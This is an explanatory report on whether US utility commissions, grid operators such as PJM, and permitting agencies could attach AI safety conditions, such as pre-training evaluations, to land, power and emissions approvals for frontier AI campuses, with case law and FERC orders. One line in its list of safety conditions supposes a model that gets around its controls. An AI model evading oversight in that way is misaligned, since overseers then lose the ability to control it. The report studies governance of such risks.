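# Utilities, grid operators and permitting agencies as points of control over frontier AI in the United States

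## How a large AI campus gets land, power and permits

Developers train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, on many thousands of specialized chips that work together in data centers for weeks or months. A training campus is a single site with one or more data centers that can train such a model and draws hundreds of megawatts or more. Before a campus in the United States can run, its developer needs land, electricity and environmental permits, which means dealing with landowners, county boards, utilities, grid operators, and state and federal agencies. Legislatures gave the public bodies in this group the job of keeping power reliable, electricity rates fair, and air and water clean. These bodies can delay or stop a campus, which raises the question of whether they could also set terms for the AI work inside it.

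The largest campuses now draw about as much power as a big city such as San Diego, which averages about 800 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking from November, puts the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 MW of power for computing. Colossus 2, near Memphis, has 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures exclude cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI typically multiplies by 1.2 to 1.4 to account for these, so a campus with 1 GW of computing needs a supply of roughly 1.2 to 1.4 GW.

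### From site to first training run

A developer who wants to build a 1 GW campus faces the decisions below, several of them at the same time.

| Step | Who decides | Kind of law | What a refusal means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Private owner, or the federal agency that manages the land | Contract and property law; federal land statutes | The developer looks for another site |
| Zoning | County or city board | State zoning law and local ordinances | No campus on that site |
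| Electric service | Local utility | The utility's tariff and a negotiated contract | No grid power, unless a regulator or court orders service |
| Load study | Grid operator or utility | Tariffs and state rules | A wait for new lines or power plants |
| New plants and special rates | State utility commission | State utility statutes | The utility cannot charge customers for the plants, so it is unlikely to build them |
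| Air and water | Usually a state agency; the Army Corps of Engineers for most wetlands | Clean Air Act, Clean Water Act, state law | No on-site generators, or no discharge or filling of wetlands |

Land is usually the easiest part, and a private sale can close in months. Project Bolt, a planned campus in Pennsylvania, could cover 700 acres and hold 18 buildings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). A private seller may ask for any lawful terms the buyer will accept. On federal land, an agency such as the Bureau of Land Management has to authorize the project, under statutes that vary by agency. In July 2025, the Energy Department picked four sites where it would invite companies to build AI data centers and power plants.

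The project then goes to the county or city. Farmland often needs rezoning, which requires hearings and a vote by local officials. How long this takes depends on the local meeting schedule, the strength of the opposition and whether anyone sues. A refusal binds only that jurisdiction, but refusals have spread. At least 81 cities and counties had moratoria on data centers in August 2026, according to a National League of Cities database that Utility Dive (2026) reported on.

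Most developers want to buy power from the local utility (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt 2026, *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*). They can also contract with a particular power plant that delivers over the grid, or use a plant of their own. A developer that buys from the utility signs a service agreement with it covering how much power the campus gets and when, who pays for new lines, and what security the developer puts down. Disputes over details can end these agreements. PowerHouse Hillwood, which plans a data center in Illinois, told federal regulators in 2026 that the utility ComEd had canceled its retail service agreement. Utility Dive traced the dispute to the timing of a security deposit.

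Before the campus can connect, engineers study how it would affect the grid. The local utility or a grid operator may run the study. A grid operator is a regional body, such as PJM in the Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, that runs the transmission system and power market across several utilities. The grid has room for new customers during most hours of the year, but planners size it for the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. If the campus would endanger supply in those hours, Lawson and colleagues explain, it has to wait until new infrastructure removes the risk. A refusal at this stage is therefore mostly a delay. *Large Load Reform*, an analysis by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports waits as long as seven years in some regions.

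A large AI campus often gets transmission service through an intermediary rather than directly from the grid operator. In PJM, an "Eligible Customer", typically a utility, takes the service on the campus's behalf. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC's) *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) told PJM to justify or change its rules for such service but keeps this arrangement. The grid operator's terms would therefore usually reach the AI developer through the utility.

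In Texas, a data center project can stall at the last step before it receives power. Large customers of ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state, must pass a series of reviews before they receive a final "approval to energize". On August 3, 2026, the governor ordered an audit of every data center in that process, to be completed before any project moved forward, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The order applied to 17 large loads, mostly data centers, that needed only the final approval. Together they would eventually draw about 6.6 GW. ERCOT aimed to report by December 10. The audit covers ownership, public support and local impacts as well as electrical matters, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects* (2026).

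If the utility must build power plants or lines to serve the campus, it generally needs approval from the state utility commission, which regulates retail electric service. The commission reviews whether the spending is prudent. Its main concern is that the developer will leave or never arrive, and the remaining customers will have to pay for plants nobody needs. *Governing the Energy Bottleneck* (Wiseman and McHale, 2026) describes how Georgia Power raised its forecast of growth through 2030 from 400 MW to 6,600 MW, and how Microsoft, itself a large customer, objected that the forecast included projects that had not yet chosen Georgia. Commission review can take most of a year. Meta announced its Louisiana campus in December 2024, and the state commission voted on the utility's supply plan in August 2025. Building a gas plant takes another one to three years, Lawson and colleagues estimate.

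The air permits a campus needs depend on what it burns. Under the Clean Air Act, a developer may need a New Source Review permit before building generators. For major sources in areas that meet air quality standards, the agency has one year to decide on that permit once the application is complete. A large source of pollution also needs an operating permit, which must be renewed at least every five years. Air permitting is a minor obstacle for a campus on grid power. The Congressional Research Service found that Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025 but listed only 184 New Source Review permits for them, the vast majority for diesel backup engines. A campus with its own gas plant faces a much heavier review. A developer may also need water permits if construction fills wetlands or a plant discharges cooling water.

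Agencies can also offer faster permit reviews in exchange for commitments. Under an order that Pennsylvania's governor signed in August 2026, a data center developer that agrees to bring new power supplies and pay its full grid costs gets its state permits reviewed on a rolling basis. Other developers must first get all their local permits, Utility Dive reported.

Training can begin once the utility has turned on the power and the chips are installed. Usually, nobody has asked during this process which model the chips will train. The developer may not know yet, since a campus can run many jobs at once and outlasts any one model.

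### Who regulates electricity, and by what standards

Since 1935, the Federal Power Act has divided electricity regulation between FERC and the states. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, meaning sales to a buyer who will resell the power. States regulate retail sales to final users, local distribution and most decisions about where power plants go. For the example campus, FERC regulates the high-voltage lines that bring power to the region, and the state commission regulates the utility's sale of that power to the campus. Most of Texas is an exception because its grid exchanges almost no power with other states. The division is still changing for large customers. According to S&P Global, a Senate bill called the POWER Up Act would give FERC express authority over connecting customers of 100 MW or more directly to interstate lines, while leaving siting and retail service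 to the states.

Both levels of government apply similar standards, which go back to a bargain that states struck with utilities in the early 1900s. A utility got a monopoly in its territory, and in return it accepted regulated rates and had to serve everyone there.

Regulated rates must be "just and reasonable". In practice, a state commission adds up the utility's cost of providing service, including a fair return for investors, and divides the total by the electricity it expects customers to use. The rate must be high enough to keep the utility solvent and low enough to protect customers who cannot go to a competitor. The Congressional Research Service's *The Legal Framework of the Federal Power Act* (2020) explains that in federal law the same standard also covers rules and practices that affect rates. This gives regulators considerable discretion, but only over the price and terms of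 electric service.

Utilities must also avoid undue discrimination, which means treating similar customers differently without a reason that utility law accepts, usually a difference in cost. Wiseman and McHale cite a federal court in Washington State that accepted a separate rate for a class including cryptocurrency miners because the local utility had justified each element of the rate. In 2024 FERC rejected a special wholesale rate for large loads because the evidence of higher costs was too weak. A utility that required safety tests from an AI company, but nothing comparable from a steel mill of the same size, would have to explain how that difference in treatment related to electricity.

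Under the duty to serve, a utility must connect new customers in its territory, give them adequate service and keep providing it. Jermyn and Zimmerman (2025), in *Utilities' Duty to Serve in an Era of End-Use Electrification*, trace the duty to English judges who required the owners of mills and ferries, often the only ones in reach, to serve all customers. American courts later applied it to railroads that gave favored shippers such as Standard Oil lower rates, and every state now has a statute on the subject. The duty covers only "reasonable" extensions of service, and the extension a 1 GW campus needs may not qualify. A utility can make the campus wait for a new line and pay for it. But it would be much harder for a utility to justify turning away a customer over what its computers do if that customer meets every term of the tariff.

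### Why these approvals can hold up frontier AI

Data centers go up faster than the grid grows, so a developer can own the land and the chips but have no power to run them. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which also draws on Epoch AI, gives a range from just over one year to about 3.6 years. Companies typically ask for power within about two years, Fortune (2026) reported, but power projects that came online in 2025 had taken a median of five years from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation.

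According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held, a campus planned to match the record at opening would have about a tenth of the record capacity if it opened two years late. But delaying one campus would not necessarily delay frontier AI, because the large developers have several sites and can shift work among them.

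### Safety conditions, and five questions to ask about them

A safety condition is a requirement about the AI work itself, attached to an approval for land, power or emissions. Four examples cover most of what such a condition might contain:

- Evaluation before training: the developer tests its existing models for dangerous abilities, and shows the results to the agency, before it starts a larger run.
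- Incident reporting: the developer notifies the agency within a fixed time when a model causes serious harm or gets around its controls.
- Security of model weights: the developer protects the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft, since anyone who copies them has the model.
- A power to halt training: the agency can order a run to stop, and can cut the power if the developer refuses.

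Most of the conditions that regulators already place on data centers have nothing to do with AI. For example, an AI company may have to pay for a substation. It may also face curtailment, an ordered cut in power use when the grid is short of power. Curtailment can interrupt a training run, but it depends on the state of the grid and would apply even if the model were harmless.

Whether a particular body could impose a safety condition and make it work depends on five questions. Some of them are contested even for ordinary grid matters. In July 2026, for example, Texas's utility commission required data centers and other large computing loads to stay connected through brief voltage disturbances, and Utility Dive reported objections to the rule.

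1. Does the body have the authority? An agency has only the powers that a legislature gave it. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, argued that the Texas commission had no statutory power to put binding operating rules on retail customers. The commission's staff answered that delegated authority was enough.

2. Is there a nexus, a link between the condition and the purpose of the law behind the approval? For the voltage rule the link is plain. On July 22, 2026 about 3,800 MW of data centers in northern Virginia dropped off the grid after a single fault on a power line. A test for whether a model can help design a weapon has no such link to reliable power, and the courts' limits on conditions bear hardest on this point.

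3. Can the body judge AI risk? Industrial customers in Texas said that ERCOT lacked the expertise to write operating rules for complex manufacturing equipment. Deciding whether a developer has tested a model well enough lies further still from what grid engineers know.

4. Can it enforce the condition after construction? Most of an agency's bargaining power comes before the campus opens, and training goes on for years afterward. Some powers do last. Air permits come up for renewal, and under the Texas rule ERCOT can keep a customer disconnected, if it poses an imminent risk to the grid, until the customer complies.

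5. Can the developer avoid it? When a utility cannot or will not serve them on acceptable terms, Wiseman and McHale observe, data companies have the money to go elsewhere. They may choose another county or another state, or build their own power plant.

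## What the courts allow a regulator to demand: NAACP v. Federal Power Commission and later rulings

In 1972, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and other groups asked the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, for a rule against job discrimination by the electric and gas companies it regulated. The proposed rule would have required companies to adopt affirmative action programs and allowed people who believed a company had discriminated against them to complain to the Commission. The Commission refused, saying that its work was economic regulation and that it saw no "necessary nexus" between that work and how utilities hired. The dispute led to the Supreme Court's *NAACP v. FPC* (1976), the main ruling on whether a power regulator may pursue a goal that has little to do with power.

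The NAACP argued more broadly that the Commission had the power, and perhaps the duty, to act because ending discrimination is in the "public interest", a phrase used throughout the Federal Power Act. According to the appeals court's opinion, hosted by Justia, Section 2 of the proposed rule declared equal employment opportunity an element of the public interest. The Commission's lawyer told the justices that the issue was whether economic regulation could serve as an "enforcement strategy", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's argument transcript.

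All eight justices who took part ruled against the NAACP on this point. Justice Stewart wrote for the Supreme Court that the words "public interest" in a regulatory statute take their meaning from the statute's purposes. The main purpose of the power and gas acts was to secure plentiful supplies of energy at reasonable prices. The Commission could also consider conservation, the environment and antitrust questions, but nobody had found anything in the acts or their history about employment discrimination. Stewart agreed that ending discrimination was an important national goal and that Congress could have given the Commission the job, but Congress had not done so.

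The NAACP's narrower argument, about rates, partly succeeded. The Commission has to keep illegal and unnecessary costs out of customers' bills, and discrimination can create such costs. If a court orders a utility to give back pay to workers it wrongly refused to hire, the utility pays twice for the same work, and the Commission should not let it recover the second payment from customers. But the ruling covers only costs that a court or the responsible agency has quantified or can quantify. The appeals court had listed six kinds of cost, including the inefficiency of minority employees demoralized by discrimination. Justice Powell wrote separately that nobody could measure that cost, or the cost of boycotts, without speculation.

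A footnote in the opinion explains why the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could prohibit job discrimination by its licensees when the Federal Power Commission could not. In 1974 the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reviewed five federal regulators and found that only the FCC had such rules. The justices thought those rules defensible because the FCC had to ensure that programming reflected the tastes and viewpoints of minority groups. Nobody had argued that a utility's choice of employees affects the supply of power in the way a station's choice of employees affects what it broadcasts.

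A power regulator that wanted to require AI safety tests would have a weaker case than the NAACP did, because the Commission regulated the utilities accused of discrimination, whereas an AI developer is usually only a utility's customer. The ruling interprets federal statutes, so state courts can read their own utility laws more broadly, but a state commission that relied on the words "public interest" alone would face the same argument.

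### A cost rule survives where a safety rule would fail

California used the costs of a safety-related problem as grounds to act on it. A 1976 state law barred new nuclear plants until a state energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated method for permanently disposing of high-level waste. The utilities Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act left nuclear safety to the federal government. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983).

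The Court agreed that the federal government controls radiological safety, but said the states keep their traditional authority over whether a plant is needed, what it costs and how land is used. The case therefore depended on California's reason for the law. The state said that without a permanent disposal site, spent fuel would fill the storage pools, and utilities would face unpredictable costs or have to shut reactors down. A legislative committee had described the problem as "largely economic". The utilities replied that the law had grown out of a ballot initiative about safety. The justices declined to look for the legislature's true motive and accepted the economic purpose.

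If California had given safety as its reason for banning new nuclear plants, it would have lost. Justice Blackmun's concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development* summarizes the majority's reasons. The federal government had occupied the whole field of nuclear safety, and a state's judgment that nuclear power was too dangerous would contradict the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's finding that construction could go ahead. A ban based on safety would also defeat Congress's aim of making the technology safe enough for wide use. Blackmun disagreed and would have let states stop construction for safety reasons.

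Courts have not always accepted a state's stated reason. *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (Heflin 2023) describes two Vermont statutes that required the state's only nuclear plant to get the legislature's permission to keep running past 2012. Vermont said it wanted more renewable energy and cheaper power. A federal appeals court struck the statutes down in 2013 after finding in the legislative record that legislators had discussed both radiation and how to avoid federal preemption. In 2019 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining but split three ways over the reasoning. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three justices, doubted that courts should examine legislators' motives at all. Three others agreed with the result but refused to join that part of the opinion.

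The nuclear cases apply only partly to AI. They concern the division of power between the federal government and the states, and Congress has passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI, although federal preemption of state AI law is still disputed. In addition, California's legislature wrote the moratorium, whereas a utility commission acting alone would need to find the authority in its existing statute. The California Public Utilities Commission (1980) declined to reopen proceedings involving Pacific Gas and Electric, in part because radiological safety was outside its jurisdiction and expertise.

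### Conditions on land-use permits

County boards get their power over a campus from zoning law, and the Constitution's Takings Clause limits the conditions they can attach to a building permit. Under that clause the government must pay for private property that it takes for public use. The Supreme Court developed the limits in four cases, which the latest, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), explains:

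- In *Nollan* (1987), a state commission would let a family build a house by the beach only if the family let the public walk across its property. The Court required an "essential nexus" between a condition and the government's reason for regulating the land.
- In *Dolan* (1994), a city wanted part of an owner's land for flood control and traffic improvements. The Court added "rough proportionality": the government may not ask for more than it needs to offset the harm from the development.
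- In *Koontz* (2013), the Court applied both requirements to demands for money.
- In *Sheetz*, a California county charged a man $23,420 for traffic improvements before he could put a small prefabricated home on his land. It took the sum from a fee schedule that the county board had adopted. The Court held that conditions imposed by a legislature get no exemption, but left open whether the county could rely on a schedule instead of studying each project.

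If trucks building a campus will wear out a county road, the county can ask the developer to repair it, because the project causes the damage. It cannot ask for a new library across the county or make the developer rebuild every road in the area. In *Sheetz*, Justice Barrett gave the example of a planning commission that wants to hold its holiday party in an applicant's backyard. Courts step in because the owner may well agree, since the permit is worth more to her than an evening's use of her yard.

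Many AI safety conditions would fall outside this test. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, pointed out in *Sheetz* that the test applies only when the government would have to pay for making the same demand outside the permit process. An order to test a model takes neither land nor money for the government. An order to pay for a county AI laboratory comes much closer to meeting the test. So does an order to hand over a copy of the model weights, because the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Even when the takings test does not apply, the county needs authority under state zoning law to impose a condition.

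### Conditions on water permits

Some permitting statutes are broader than the Federal Power Act. The U.S. Supreme Court case *PUD No. 1 of Jefferson County v. Washington Department of Ecology* (1994) concerned a hydroelectric project that a city and a local utility district planned on the Dosewallips River in Washington State. Their design would have left between 65 and 155 cubic feet of water per second in a 1.2-mile stretch of the river, depending on the season. The state demanded between 100 and 200 to protect salmon and steelhead trout.

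The project needed a federal license, and under section 401 of the Clean Water Act the state first had to certify that it would meet water quality requirements. The developers argued that the state could set conditions only on what the project discharged into the river, and that the minimum flow was unrelated to the discharges. The Court disagreed, holding that once a project involves a discharge, the state may set conditions on "the activity as a whole".

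That phrase may not cover the computing inside a campus that fills a wetland, because the Supreme Court added that the state's authority was "not unbounded". The state had to tie its conditions to water quality standards or to another "appropriate requirement of State law", and the justices did not say which other state laws might count. A state with an AI safety statute could argue that its statute counts, but it would have to overcome a 2023 rule in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defined these requirements as ones related to water quality.

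Even a condition with a clear nexus can fail because of how the agency writes it. San Francisco's Oceanside plant treats sewage and rainwater together, and heavy rain can force it to release untreated sewage. In 2019 the EPA added two terms to the plant's permit. One prohibited any discharge that contributed to a violation of water quality standards in the receiving waters, and the other prohibited creating pollution or a nuisance. Neither term specified what steps the city had to take. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act does not authorize such "end-result" requirements. The agency has to determine what steps a plant must take and write them into the permit.

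Justice Alito compared the EPA to teachers whose principal has told them to implement the state's math standards. The principal would be unhappy if they merely told students to pass the state test. The majority was also concerned that a discharger could follow every specific instruction in its permit and still owe up to $25,000 a day for each violation. The EPA objected that operators know their own plants best, but the Supreme Court answered that the agency can refuse to issue a permit until the applicant supplies the information the agency needs. The Ninth Circuit (2025) struck the two terms from the permit that April.

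### Agencies that claim new powers

The Supreme Court has also become less willing to accept an agency's own view of its powers. For forty years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Court overruled that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about whether fishing companies had to pay for government-required observers on their boats. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive. *In Yet Another Decision Restricting EPA Authority* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, treats the San Francisco ruling as more evidence of this change.

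Earlier rulings survive, including *PUD No. 1*, in which the Court relied partly on *Chevron*. Congress can still give an agency discretion, as it clearly did when it let FERC decide whether a rate is "just and reasonable". But a court will decide without deference whether an AI evaluation has anything to do with a rate.

The major questions doctrine makes a large new power even harder to defend. A federal agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance must point to clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court rejected a plan to cut carbon emissions by shifting electricity production from coal plants to gas and renewables. The Court noted that the EPA had based the plan on a rarely used provision, that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass something similar, and that managing the mix of power sources was outside the agency's usual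 expertise. A grid regulator has expertise in power but none in AI, so it would face a similar objection if it began to judge AI models.

These doctrines bind federal agencies. State commissions answer to state courts, some of which still defer to agencies.

### Disclosure and the First Amendment

A developer that had to publish its evaluation results could argue that the government was forcing it to speak. The government would answer that the results are facts about a commercial product. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts apply a lenient test to required commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial, and a much stricter one to most other compelled speech. A count of security incidents would probably fit the lenient test, but a public statement on whether a model endangers humanity probably would not, because that is a contested opinion. In 2024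 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

These protections still apply in the utility setting. FIRE reports that in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Public Utilities Commission of California* (1986), the Supreme Court set aside a state commission's order that the company carry a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. An agency could reduce the legal risk by asking for a confidential report on specified tests instead of a public statement.

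### The worked example: no power until the model passes

Suppose a state utility commission approves a utility's contract with a 1 GW data center campus, but only on the condition that the campus gets no electricity until the developer shows that its model passed a dangerous-capability evaluation. The evaluation might test how much the model helps a novice make a biological weapon. Suppose also that the commission acts under an ordinary statute covering adequate service, reasonable rates and the public interest.

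The developer's best argument would be that the commission lacks authority, because a model's ability to help design a pathogen does not raise electric bills or cause outages. Under the reasoning in *NAACP*, the phrase "public interest" does not supply that authority. The utility could also invoke its duty to serve and the rule against undue discrimination.

The wording is also vague. The commission has not said what the test is, what score counts as passing, who will run it or which model it applies to, and the developer may train dozens of models on the campus. The San Francisco ruling applies only to the Clean Water Act, but a developer could make the same fair-notice argument under state law. The commission could fix the wording by specifying a protocol and a threshold, but it would then be writing detailed rules for model development, which would make its lack of authority more obvious.

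The commission's lack of authority should be enough for the developer to win. The developer's other objections are weaker. The takings test probably does not apply, because the commission is not asking for property, and a First Amendment claim would be modest if the results stayed confidential.

If the state legislature passed the same condition as a statute, the commission would have the authority to apply it. Congress could give FERC the same authority. The developer could then raise only constitutional claims and, against a state law, arguments about federal preemption and interstate commerce.

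Conditions that power regulators could defend look quite different:

| Condition | Harm it prevents | Link to the regulator's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment that lets the grid operator cut the campus's demand | Blackouts when power is short | Direct: reliable service |
| Security for the campus's electrical controls | An intruder switching hundreds of megawatts on or off | Direct: reliable service |
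| A deposit or guarantee from the developer | Other customers paying for plants the campus no longer needs | Direct: reasonable rates |
| A dangerous-capability evaluation | Misuse of the model, anywhere in the world | None in an ordinary utility statute |

A regulator that demands financial security can also satisfy proportionality by matching the amount to the risk other customers bear. Suppose a utility spends $900 million on lines and plants for one campus and plans to recover the money evenly over 15 years. If the campus closes after five years, about $600 million remains unpaid, ignoring interest and any resale value. A guarantee that starts at $900 million and falls by $60 million a year would match that risk. A $3 billion guarantee would far exceed the risk, and the developer could fairly call it a penalty.

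### Could AI risk count as a risk to the grid?

The best argument for fitting an AI evaluation into an existing mandate starts with the reliability section that Congress added to the Federal Power Act in 2005. Under that section, an industry body called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation drafts mandatory standards, and FERC approves them. The standards can bind users of the high-voltage grid as well as its owners and operators. Congress defined reliable operation to include avoiding cascading failures after a sudden disturbance, and expressly counted cybersecurity incidents as disturbances.

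A large campus that takes power from the high-voltage grid is arguably a user. A model trained there might be good at finding weaknesses in the software that runs substations, and someone could steal the model or misuse it to cause a blackout. On this argument, a standard requiring the developer to test for this ability before training a stronger model would protect the grid from a cybersecurity incident. The standard would not depend on a vague phrase such as "public interest" or need FERC to care about AI risk in general.

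But the danger does not come from the campus's connection to the grid. An attacker could run a stolen copy of the model in another country, and the developer could train the same model on a campus in another region or on one with its own power plant. Cutting off one campus would leave the substations as vulnerable as before. Congress referred to cybersecurity protection for grid facilities, which most naturally means securing the facilities themselves. If FERC could also regulate anyone who uses grid power to make something an attacker might use, it could regulate most of the software industry.

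The Supreme Court rejected a similar step in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022). The federal workplace safety agency had told large employers to require vaccination or regular testing for COVID-19. The Court blocked the rule because the agency's job was to address workplace dangers, and the virus was a danger everywhere. An AI-assisted attack threatens the grid in much the same way that it threatens banks and hospitals. Even if FERC won, it could require testing only for attacks on the power system and would have no basis to ask about biological weapons.

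A narrower version of the argument is sound. Grid operators care about abrupt changes in demand, such as the sudden loss of data center load in Virginia in July. If a developer lets AI agents control a campus's batteries, cooling or computing load, an error by those agents could cause a similar change. A reliability regulator could reasonably require tests of those agents, or require the developer to keep models in training away from the controls. These would be safety conditions in a limited sense, since they concern what an AI system can do, and they are clearly connected to the grid.

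A state commission could also try a cost argument like California's. If a model causes a serious accident and the government orders its developer to stop training, the campus may stop paying for power, and other customers may have to pay for the plants built for it. A commission could therefore ask for a larger guarantee, and perhaps reduce it for developers that pass an independent evaluation. It would not have to judge the model itself, just as the Federal Power Commission did not have to decide who had suffered discrimination before disallowing back pay.

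This is probably the most that an ordinary utility statute could support, and the evidence for it is thin. No commission has a record of campus closures from which to calculate the risk, let alone data showing that evaluated developers close campuses less often. Justice Powell's objection to speculative costs would apply, and FERC has already rejected one special rate for large loads for lack of evidence. The commissioners' stated concern about costs would also have to be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a federal agency's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the record showed that the reason was contrived.

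### What a voluntary settlement can add

A developer can promise things in a settlement that a regulator could not order. Utility cases often end in settlements among the utility, large customers, consumer advocates and the commission's staff. A developer could agree, for example, to send evaluation results to the state attorney general 30 days before each large training run. Delay is expensive, so a developer might make such a promise to get its campus approved even a few months sooner.

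In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a court may approve a settlement that gives broader relief than the court could have ordered after a trial. The settlement must still resolve a dispute within the court's jurisdiction and further the aims of the law behind the case. If a commission applied the same standard, an AI term in an electricity settlement could easily fail the requirement to further the law's aims.

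A developer's consent also does not give an agency new powers. If the commission writes the developer's promise into its order and the developer breaks it, the developer can argue that the commission has no authority to enforce it. FERC has faced this problem in hydropower licensing, where settlements often include promises beyond its jurisdiction. It normally leaves those promises out of the license, and the parties can put them in a separate contract.

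A separate contract avoids the limits on the commission, but someone has to be willing and able to enforce it. The attorney general could sue over the missing evaluation results if the state had signed the agreement and had authority to do so. A consumer advocate who joined the case to keep rates down would have little reason to sue. A court might award damages, but these are hard to calculate for a safety test that never happened, so the parties would do better to set a fixed payment in advance. They could also make suspending the power supply a remedy, but the utility would probably need the commission's approval for that term.

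The regulator must also be careful about how it obtains the promise. If it refuses or delays service because a developer will not agree to an AI term, the term is no longer voluntary, and the developer can challenge it as a condition. If it gives priority to developers who sign, the others can complain of undue discrimination. A government leasing its own land has more freedom to choose its terms because it is acting as a landlord as well as a regulator.

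## FERC and PJM: can a grid operator refuse a data center or set terms for it?

PJM runs the grid and power market for over 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., including the dense cluster of data centers in northern Virginia. In August 2025 its board expected peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centers. One utility in the region, AES Ohio, forecast enough new load by 2032 to nearly triple its peak. If power plants and lines fall behind demand, PJM could try to turn some data centers away, or it could connect them on the condition that they use less power when the grid is short of power.

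FERC has to approve PJM's tariff, so it ruled on both questions in a series of orders between November 2024 and October 2026. It let PJM set strict terms for how some data center campuses use the grid, including equipment that cuts their power. It did not confirm that PJM may refuse a campus, and it blocked most of PJM's plan for cutting off data centers during shortages. None of the terms concerned the AI work on a campus.

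### Amazon's campus beside a nuclear plant

The dispute began at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Talen Energy, the plant's majority owner, had built a data center campus next door and sold it to Amazon in March 2024. The campus was to use co-location, where a data center sits beside a power plant and connects on the plant's side of the grid connection. Co-location can save years of waiting for new lines, and it may save money because a customer that takes little power from the grid may avoid paying for the grid.

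An existing agreement among PJM, the plant and the local utility, PPL, allowed 300 MW of co-located load. The three parties asked FERC to approve an amendment that would raise the limit to 480 MW. Two other utilities, Exelon and American Electric Power, objected that the campus would still rely on the grid and that other customers could have to pay up to $140 million a year for the campus's share of the costs.

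FERC rejected the amendment on November 1, 2024, by two votes to one. FERC accepts departures from PJM's standard connection agreement only when something unusual about a project makes them necessary, and the majority found that PJM had not shown this. The decision left the original 300 MW in place and did not settle whether co-location was acceptable in general. Willie Phillips, then FERC's chairman, dissented, arguing that the rejection would harm grid reliability and national security because the country needed power for AI.

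In June 2025 Talen announced that it would sell Amazon up to 1,920 MW through 2042, and that the campus would switch to ordinary delivery over the grid. The rejection changed how the campus connected, and the project grew much larger.

In February 2025 FERC opened a wider inquiry. It ordered PJM and the utilities that own its transmission lines either to show that their tariff was still lawful without clear rules for co-location or to explain what changes would fix it (*Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing*, 2025). FERC was concerned that developers could not tell what steps they had to take.

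### The Energy Department's proposal

On October 23, 2025, while that inquiry was under way, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to go further. He used a 1977 law that lets the Secretary propose rules FERC must consider. Wright proposed standard national procedures for connecting any load above 20 MW to interstate transmission lines. A 1 GW campus is fifty times that size. The proposal also called for studying large loads together with new power plants, because a plant built near a data center can reduce the need for new lines.

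Wright argued that connecting a large customer directly to an interstate line is part of interstate transmission, which Congress authorized FERC to regulate. FERC has regulated the connection of power plants on similar grounds for more than twenty years. But it had let states and their utilities handle the connection of retail customers, and many state regulators wanted to keep it that way.

FERC announced in April 2026 that it agreed action was needed. In June it issued separate orders to grid operators instead of a national rule. The law firm White & Case notes that FERC kept the rulemaking open for regions without a grid operator.

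### The December 2025 order and its new services

FERC decided the co-location inquiry on December 18, 2025. It found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable, mainly because the tariff had no clear terms for co-location and offered nothing suitable to customers willing to limit what they took from the grid. The gap had led to unequal treatment of similar projects, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025).

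FERC told PJM to create three new transmission services alongside its existing network service. For example, a campus might use 1,000 MW and sit beside an 800 MW power plant.

| Service | What the campus can take from the grid | When PJM can cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Network service (existing) | All 1,000 MW, and it pays on that basis even when the plant supplies most of it | Only when PJM has to cut firm customers |
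| Interim network service | Up to 1,000 MW, until the utility finishes the upgrades needed for full service | Before firm customers |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed amount, such as 200 MW | On the same footing as network service, up to 200 MW |
| Non-firm contract demand | An amount it reserves when the grid has room | Before firm customers |

With firm contract demand of 200 MW, the campus pays for a much smaller share of the grid, but it must immediately cut its use from 1,000 MW to 200 MW if the power plant fails. PJM does not have to serve anything above the reserved amount, and under non-firm service it does not have to serve the campus at all when the grid is full (Mondaq, *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers*, 2025).

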